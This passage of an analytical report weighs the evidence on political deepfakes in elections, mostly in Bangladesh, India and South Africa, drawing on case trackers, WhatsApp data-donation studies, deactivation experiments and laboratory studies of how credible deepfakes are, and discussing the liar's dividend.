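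In Indonesia's best-known case, cartoon avatars made Prabowo Subianto, a former general whom critics accuse of human rights abuses, look likeable. Voters could see that they were cartoons, so the case involved no deception of this kind. Supporters of an allied politician also used a deepfake of the late dictator Suharto. Kapoor and Narayanan coded only one of the four Indonesian cases as deceptive, a video that seemed to show Prabowo speaking Arabic. One may reasonably object to propaganda that makes voters forget a candidate's past, but a free press is a better remedy for it than a deepfake detector, and artists could have drawn the avatars cheaply.

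The two most famous Western cases have the same gaps in evidence. Before the New Hampshire primary, voters received calls in which a clone of Biden's voice asked them not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, fined the man responsible $6 million. The fine was a stronger official response than any in the Asian and African cases above, and it relied on robocall rules that predate generative AI. Kapoor and Narayanan consider the effect on voters unclear, since the trick worked only on people who believed the president was phoning them personally.

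In the fake Slovak audio of 2023, the leader of the liberal party seemed to discuss rigging votes and raising the price of beer. His party then lost the election, but the loss doesn't prove that the recording caused it, and the same is true of Begum's defeat. If commentators accept Slovakia as proof that a deepfake changed an election, their strongest example is in the EU. Those who reject it for lack of evidence must also reject the cases from Pakistan and Bangladesh.

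### Sexualised fakes of women politicians

Individual cases are much stronger evidence of harm to the people involved. Tasnim Jara, a doctor and politician in Bangladesh, is a well-documented example from the year after the 2024 elections. The Business Standard's *Dismislab debunks sexualised posts, drug ads targeted at Tasnim Jara* reports that Dismislab fact-checkers found 62 Facebook posts about her between March and August 2025. The posts included manipulated images, AI videos, fake audio and invented news graphics, and some used deepfakes of her to advertise drugs. Together they had nearly 7.4 million views and more than 34,000 comments, most of them degrading.

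The 7.4 million views came from a smaller number of people and cover cheapfakes as well as deepfakes, but the audience for her humiliation was clearly very large. A Dismislab researcher told Prothom Alo, a Bangladeshi newspaper, that misinformation of this kind appears whenever women stand for office. Another fact-checker feared that it would push women out of public life. To test this, researchers would have to follow women who considered standing but didn't, and incident trackers don't list them.

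*Generative Propaganda* helps explain why sexual deepfakes and fraudulent advertisements spread widely while hostile political fakes stayed rare. People who make sexual deepfakes or scam ads usually have no public reputation to protect, and scammers are already breaking the law. The researchers observed both kinds in Taiwan, in India and globally. American women were also targets. Besides the deepfake of Ocasio-Cortez, WIRED's list includes fake images of Kamala Harris as a sex worker. The harm is well established in the Global South, but the cases don't show that it was greater there. A Bangladeshi candidate may have fewer ways to get a fake removed or sue its maker. That would be a good reason to expect worse consequences, and it deserves a proper comparison.

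### The campaigns of 2026

Bangladesh voted again on 12 February 2026, and AI was far more prominent than before. Activate Rights, a non-profit, studied the campaign from December to just after the vote. IANS's *AI‑generated deception widely used to shape Bangladesh election outcomes* reports that the group found explicit AI images of women candidates, who received a disproportionate amount of online abuse although they were only 4% of those standing.

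Much of the new material showed people who don't exist. Islam, writing for Dismislab, describes a video of an AI-made shopkeeper who complains that members of the Bangladesh Nationalist Party eat at his shop without paying, and who says he will vote for the party's Islamist rival, Jamaat. The video is deceptive but isn't a deepfake, because no real person seems to say anything. Conventional deepfakes also circulated. Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh’s 2026 election* (2026) mentions invented statements attributed to the exiled former prime minister Sheikh Hasina, and a video in which Malaysia's former leader Mahathir Mohamad seemed to recognise her as the country's legitimate ruler.

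So deepfakes in Bangladesh went from a few notable videos to being much more common in two years, though different people did the monitoring and the political contest had changed, with Hasina's party banned from standing. The tools also became better and cheaper everywhere, so an increase in Bangladesh alone doesn't show that the gap with the West grew. Van Damme found no comprehensive data on deepfakes in the 2025 elections, because news coverage had declined. Less coverage also makes it harder to interpret the number of cases reported in Brazil's general election of October 2026, the first since its electoral court banned deepfakes from campaigns. A fall could mean that the ban worked or that journalists had lost interest.

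## How many deepfakes reached WhatsApp users, and what effect they had

Trackers list only the fakes that somebody noticed, so researchers need a sample of ordinary messages to find out how much of what people saw was fake. The best sample from the 2024 elections comes from India. About 1% of the images in it were AI-made, and very few of those were about politics. Experiments on WhatsApp suggest that seeing less false content for a few weeks does little to change what people believe, though a deepfake can still damage the person it shows.

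### Ordinary groups in Uttar Pradesh

*The hype versus the reality of generative AI in elections* (Chauchard and Garimella, 2026) draws on data donated by 3,547 people in nine districts of Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, around the general election. Software on each donor's phone blurred faces before the researchers received anything. The data, collected between March and July 2024, covered roughly 6,500 groups, 5.5 million messages and 2.1 million images.

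The researchers took a random tenth of the images, about 210,000. Google's AI model Gemma 3 picked out those that might be AI-made, OpenAI's GPT-4o checked the selection, and human experts reviewed 3,158 flagged images. By this count, 0.7% of the images were AI-made.

That figure is too low, because an AI image that Gemma missed never reached the later checks. The researchers estimated how many it missed by testing it on images of known origin and auditing images it had discarded, then scaled up the count. If a filter catches 64 out of every 100 AI images, a detected share of 0.7% means a true share of 0.7 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.1%, which is their corrected estimate. The margin of error runs from 0.9% to 1.8%. Gemma caught 98% of test images from one generator, Stable Diffusion XL, but only 49% from FLUX.1, whose pictures are more photorealistic. Even if every AI image in the sample had been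 as hard to catch as the FLUX.1 images, the share would be only about 1.4%.

Two-thirds of the AI images were greetings and similar pleasantries, and another 23% were art or entertainment. Only 3.7% were explicitly political, or about four in every 10,000 images of any kind, and a political AI image isn't necessarily a deepfake. The small amount of misinformation was mostly pseudoscientific health claims and idealised pictures of infrastructure. Of the few partisan AI images, 84% favoured the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). AI images were less likely than others to carry WhatsApp's "forwarded many times" label, perhaps because their glossy look puts people off.

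The study covers one state, and blurring faces may have hidden some face-swap deepfakes. It also leaves out video, which is a more serious gap. Nemani and Garimella's *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models* found that, in donations from the same state and election, 10.3% of political videos had been "forwarded many times", against 1.4% of political images. According to a World Economic Forum article (2024), India's deepfake tipline received fewer deepfakes than videos with a synthetic audio track. Many people would call those videos deepfakes too if the voice imitates a real person, and a count of images misses all of them.

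Smaller studies of the most widely forwarded content give similar results. In a study of 500 mobile internet users in Uttar Pradesh, described by Tech Policy Press, 1% of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages contained AI content. Garimella, in *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, also found very little AI content among more than 2,000 viral items from rural India, this time including videos. Unlike the greetings in the larger study, the few items found there included deceptive material, propaganda and political memes.

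Deepfakes were rare in ordinary Indian WhatsApp chats in 2024, but that doesn't show whether they were rarer there than in American or European chats.

### Political groups in South Africa

Gondwe (2025) came to a very different conclusion in *AI-Driven Disinformation and Political Influence on WhatsApp in South Africa's 2024 Elections*. His team collected 22,384 messages from 47 politically active groups between February and June 2024, and he writes that such groups became "saturated" with convincing AI content.

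However, Gondwe never says how many of the 22,384 messages were AI-made. He describes the fake videos of Biden, Trump and Eminem, and mentions fake audio of Julius Malema, the leader of the opposition Economic Freedom Fighters (EFF). His main percentages cover all messages flagged as false or misleading, whether or not they were made with AI. Of these, 41% appealed to fear, 32% appealed to identity and 27% imitated journalism.

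Gondwe's audience figures are also shaky, though he calls both upper bounds. He estimates that the Eminem video reached up to 173,000 people, based on the combined membership of the EFF groups where it circulated. WhatsApp groups hold at most 1,024 people, so 173,000 members would fill at least 169 groups, but he studied 47. For the Trump video, he got 158,000 by adding group members to views on platforms such as TikTok or YouTube. In the one path he traced in detail, the Trump video spread from one large group to only five others, through three people who belonged to several groups.

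Much of the difference between Gondwe's findings and the Indian study's comes from the choice of groups. Gondwe's assistants looked for political groups through public invitation links and personal contacts, while the Indian donors shared whatever groups they were in. Only about 10% of the groups in Nemani and Garimella's data had an explicitly political label. Public links can also skew a sample towards particular parties. *Images and Misinformation in Political Groups*, a 2020 study of over 5,000 public Indian groups, found that 24.4% belonged to the BJP or religious groups loosely supporting it and only 5% to the main opposition party.

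But in an earlier study, *What Circulates on Partisan WhatsApp in India*, Chauchard and Garimella coded around 40,000 images from local partisan groups and found few posts containing hate or misinformation. So the choice of groups probably doesn't explain everything.

Gondwe checked messages with MyFactChecker, an AI tool that no peer-reviewed study had yet validated for African languages. Bilingual coders corrected its output where necessary, which should have removed many errors. Such software needs this correction, especially when it looks for misleading claims. The AI models that Nemani and Garimella tested scored 0.67 for recognising political content but 0.26 for recognising misleading claims, on a scale where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. More importantly, Gondwe looked for disinformation, whereas Chauchard and Garimella looked for AI images whether or not they misled anyone.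 Gondwe's method would therefore not have measured how common AI content was, even if it had made no errors.

The two studies also differ in what counts as a large role for AI. Gondwe defines political influence as shaping a group's narratives, reinforcing party loyalty and amplifying messages, and explicitly excludes changing how people vote. By that definition, a deepfake of Eminem has influence if EFF supporters cheer it, even if all of them were going to vote EFF anyway. His conclusion is compatible with the Indian study's if a few deepfakes were very visible in some political groups and almost absent elsewhere.

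Gondwe's most useful evidence is that when some members posted fact-checks, others mocked the fact-checks or dismissed them as propaganda or foreign interference. He could not always tell whether people kept sharing a video because they had rejected the correction or because they had not yet seen it. Still, more fact-checkers would not have helped much in a group that rejects their corrections.

### What the other percentages measure

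Several other figures from 2024 are also low, though they measure different things. In Bangladesh, deepfakes made up less than 2% of the false content that researchers catalogued, while cheapfakes made up nearly half. Meta said that AI content was less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. Google's Project Shakti, which monitored and fact-checked Indian election content, found AI in 2% of the stories it reviewed, according to Tech Policy Press.

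| Figure | AI share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Chauchard and Garimella | about 1.1% | All images in donated groups |
| Tech Policy Press, Uttar Pradesh | 1% | Viral WhatsApp messages |
| Tech Policy Press, Project Shakti | 2% | Stories that fact-checkers reviewed |
| Bangladesh | under 2% | False content that researchers catalogued |
| Meta | under 1% | Misinformation that fact-checkers rated |

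Only the first figure describes what people in a sample of ordinary groups received. The last two show that most known falsehoods were made without AI, but not how many falsehoods there were in total. Meta's figure also combines rich and poor countries, and its fact-checkers cannot see private WhatsApp messages. If they failed to recognise deepfakes in some languages, the figure would understate how common deepfakes were.

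These numbers are also getting old. Outlook India's *Manufacturing Reality* reports that 219 of the 1,067 fact-checks BOOM published in 2025 (20.5%) involved AI content, more than double the share in 2024. Part of the rise may come from fact-checkers' growing interest in AI, but a new donation study could well find more than 1%.

### Paying people to see less

Surveys can't easily show how WhatsApp affects voters, because people who see a lot of political rumours differ from people who don't. *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds* (Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that addressed this problem before Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The researchers recruited more than 700 WhatsApp users and paid some of them, chosen at random, to turn off automatic downloads of images, video and audio for three weeks and not to open any by hand. After the vote, participants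 saw four true and four false headlines and said which they had seen before and which they believed.

Exposure clearly fell. *Does Reducing Exposure to Image and Video Content...*, a summary for CSMaP, the researchers' centre at New York University, reports that recall of false rumours dropped by 0.38 standard deviations, a unit based on how much scores vary between people. Recall of true news also fell, but by less.

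Belief did not change on average. People who had been getting political content several times a day became better at spotting false rumours, while those who rarely got any became worse. Polarisation stayed the same.

*Deactivation Experiments* (Ventura and Tucker, 2025) describes a larger version of the experiment, run in India, South Africa and Brazil before elections in 2024, with 2,220 people in the final sample. For four weeks, some participants avoided media, as in the earlier experiment, and others limited their WhatsApp use to a few minutes a day. *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* reports that these participants saw less misinformation and less uncivil political talk, but also kept up less with political news. They felt happier, but they were no better at telling true from false, and their political attitudes did not shift.

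These experiments are the best evidence on effects, because they took place during real elections in countries the claim is about. They tested all kinds of misinformation, and deepfakes were probably a small part of it. If cutting out most images and videos for a month does not change what people believe, the few deepfakes among them are unlikely to have changed many minds. But a strong effect on a few people can be lost in an average. A fake announcement that a candidate has withdrawn, like those in Bangladesh, only has to fool voters on election day, and a study of beliefs and attitudes over several weeks could easily miss that.

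Some content on WhatsApp does persuade people. For *The Effect of Social Media on Voters*, Carney (2023) randomly invited people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu to join groups run by political parties. Joining shifted their preferences towards the party that ran the group. It also made them better at telling true news from false, so the persuasion did not depend on making them more gullible.

### What one deepfake does to a viewer

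In laboratory-style experiments, researchers show participants a single fake and measure its effect immediately. Hameleers (2024), in *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation*, tested political cheapfakes and deepfakes with a similar anti-immigration message. Participants found the deepfakes less credible than the cheapfakes, and neither kind of video was more believable than the same lie in writing.

A deepfake can still do harm when viewers find it hard to believe. For *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) showed each of 802 Austrians one of four posts about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One group saw a genuine video with an accurate caption. A second group saw the same video with a misleading caption, a third saw a cheapfake and a fourth saw a deepfake. These last three posts all supported the false claim that she mainly welcomed Christian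 refugees.

Viewers rated the deepfake's credibility at 2.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.3 for the cheapfake and 3.8 for the genuine video. But viewers of either fake were more likely than viewers of the genuine video to believe that she favoured Christian refugees. Viewers rated her integrity at 3.5 after the deepfake, 3.75 after the cheapfake and 4.1 after the genuine video. Only the deepfake lowered her rating by a statistically significant amount, but the scores for the two fakes were close enough that the difference between them could be chance.

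*Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), an experiment with more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults, also found that deepfakes damaged the politicians they showed. PsyPost reports that this happened even when viewers realised the videos were fake.

Better deepfakes may have larger effects, so results from the crude ones of a few years ago may understate what today's can do. In a separate experiment that PsyPost describes, 6% of participants falsely remembered an invented political event after reading about it. The figure rose to 14% after an audio or video deepfake, and to 25% after one made with a paid service. The effect on political attitudes was modest for one of the two stories and absent for the other.

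Most of this evidence of harm comes from rich countries. The evidence makes it plausible that a deepfake would hurt a politician in Kenya or Peru, but it can't show that the harm would be greater there than in Austria.

One study compares India with the United States, though it tested verbal false claims rather than deepfakes. For *Preaching to the converted*, Daxecker and Prasad (2025) surveyed 2,885 voters in person after the 2021 election in West Bengal. Some heard a false allegation that the state government favoured a religious group in its handling of processions. The allegation moved some BJP supporters closer to the party's position but did not persuade other voters, and a correction easily undid the effect. The researchers also reanalysed an American experiment on false claims by Donald Trump, and again found that the claims persuaded only some of his own party's voters. Indian voters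 were no easier to mislead in this respect, although the two experiments differed too much for a precise comparison.

### Demand and trust

The best-known case against alarm is Felix Simon and Sacha Altay's *Don't Panic Yet*. In *Generative AI and elections*, they call current concerns "overblown". They argue that making more false content does not make people want more of it, and that most people rely on sources they already trust.

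The first half of this argument is well supported in the countries where researchers have tested it. Users in Uttar Pradesh were less inclined to forward AI images than other images, and voters in West Bengal mostly ignored falsehoods that didn't suit their party.

The argument about trust is harder to apply to India. A researcher interviewed by CASI, an India research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, cites a review in which over 80% of misinformation studies were about Western Europe or the US, and sees many reasons their results might not apply to India. One reason is that trust there is often personal. According to Rediff's *India's Misinformation Problem Is Deeply Social* (2025), misinformation moves through families, caste groups and local WhatsApp communities, and children learn to defer to their elders, so "if a parent or uncle forwards something, you don't question it."

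A German voter's trust in a newspaper offers some protection from a fake, whereas an Indian voter who trusts her uncle is more likely to believe a fake he forwards. This is a good objection to Simon and Altay, but it applies equally to a relabelled photograph, so it is a reason to worry about WhatsApp rumours in general more than about deepfakes. The experiments in Brazil, India and South Africa also included many people who presumably trusted their relatives, and their beliefs still did not change on average. However, all three countries have competitive elections, so the results may not hold in Venezuela.

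### The liar's dividend

A politician can dismiss a genuine recording as a deepfake even when deepfakes are rare, as long as voters have heard of them. Suppose journalists publish 50 damaging recordings during a campaign and only one is fake. The politicians in the 49 genuine recordings could also claim to be victims of deepfakes, so a prevalence as low as 2% would still allow many false denials.

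Chauchard and Garimella warn that hype about deepfakes may make such denials easier. If so, some campaigners who raised the alarm in 2024 may have added slightly to the problem, although voters also need to know that voice cloning exists to recognise it.

It is unclear how often politicians succeed in dismissing genuine recordings as AI fakes. The Indian politician blamed AI for three recordings and the American candidate hinted at the same explanation, but neither case shows that voters believed them. *Adjusting news accuracy perceptions after deepfakes exposure* (Ahmed, Wang and Bee, 2023) reports an experiment in India on a related question, how seeing deepfakes affects people's judgement of whether news is accurate. To measure whether denials work, researchers would have to show voters a genuine recording with and without the politician's denial.

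Weak protection could matter more when a politician falsely denies a real recording than it does for persuasion. Proving that a recording is genuine takes longer in a country with few forensic experts and with software that handles the local language badly, so the denial may stand until after the vote. Faulty detectors can also support the denial. A free tool labelled a genuine photograph in Mexico as AI-made, and a similar mistake about a recording would give a lying politician something to show the press.
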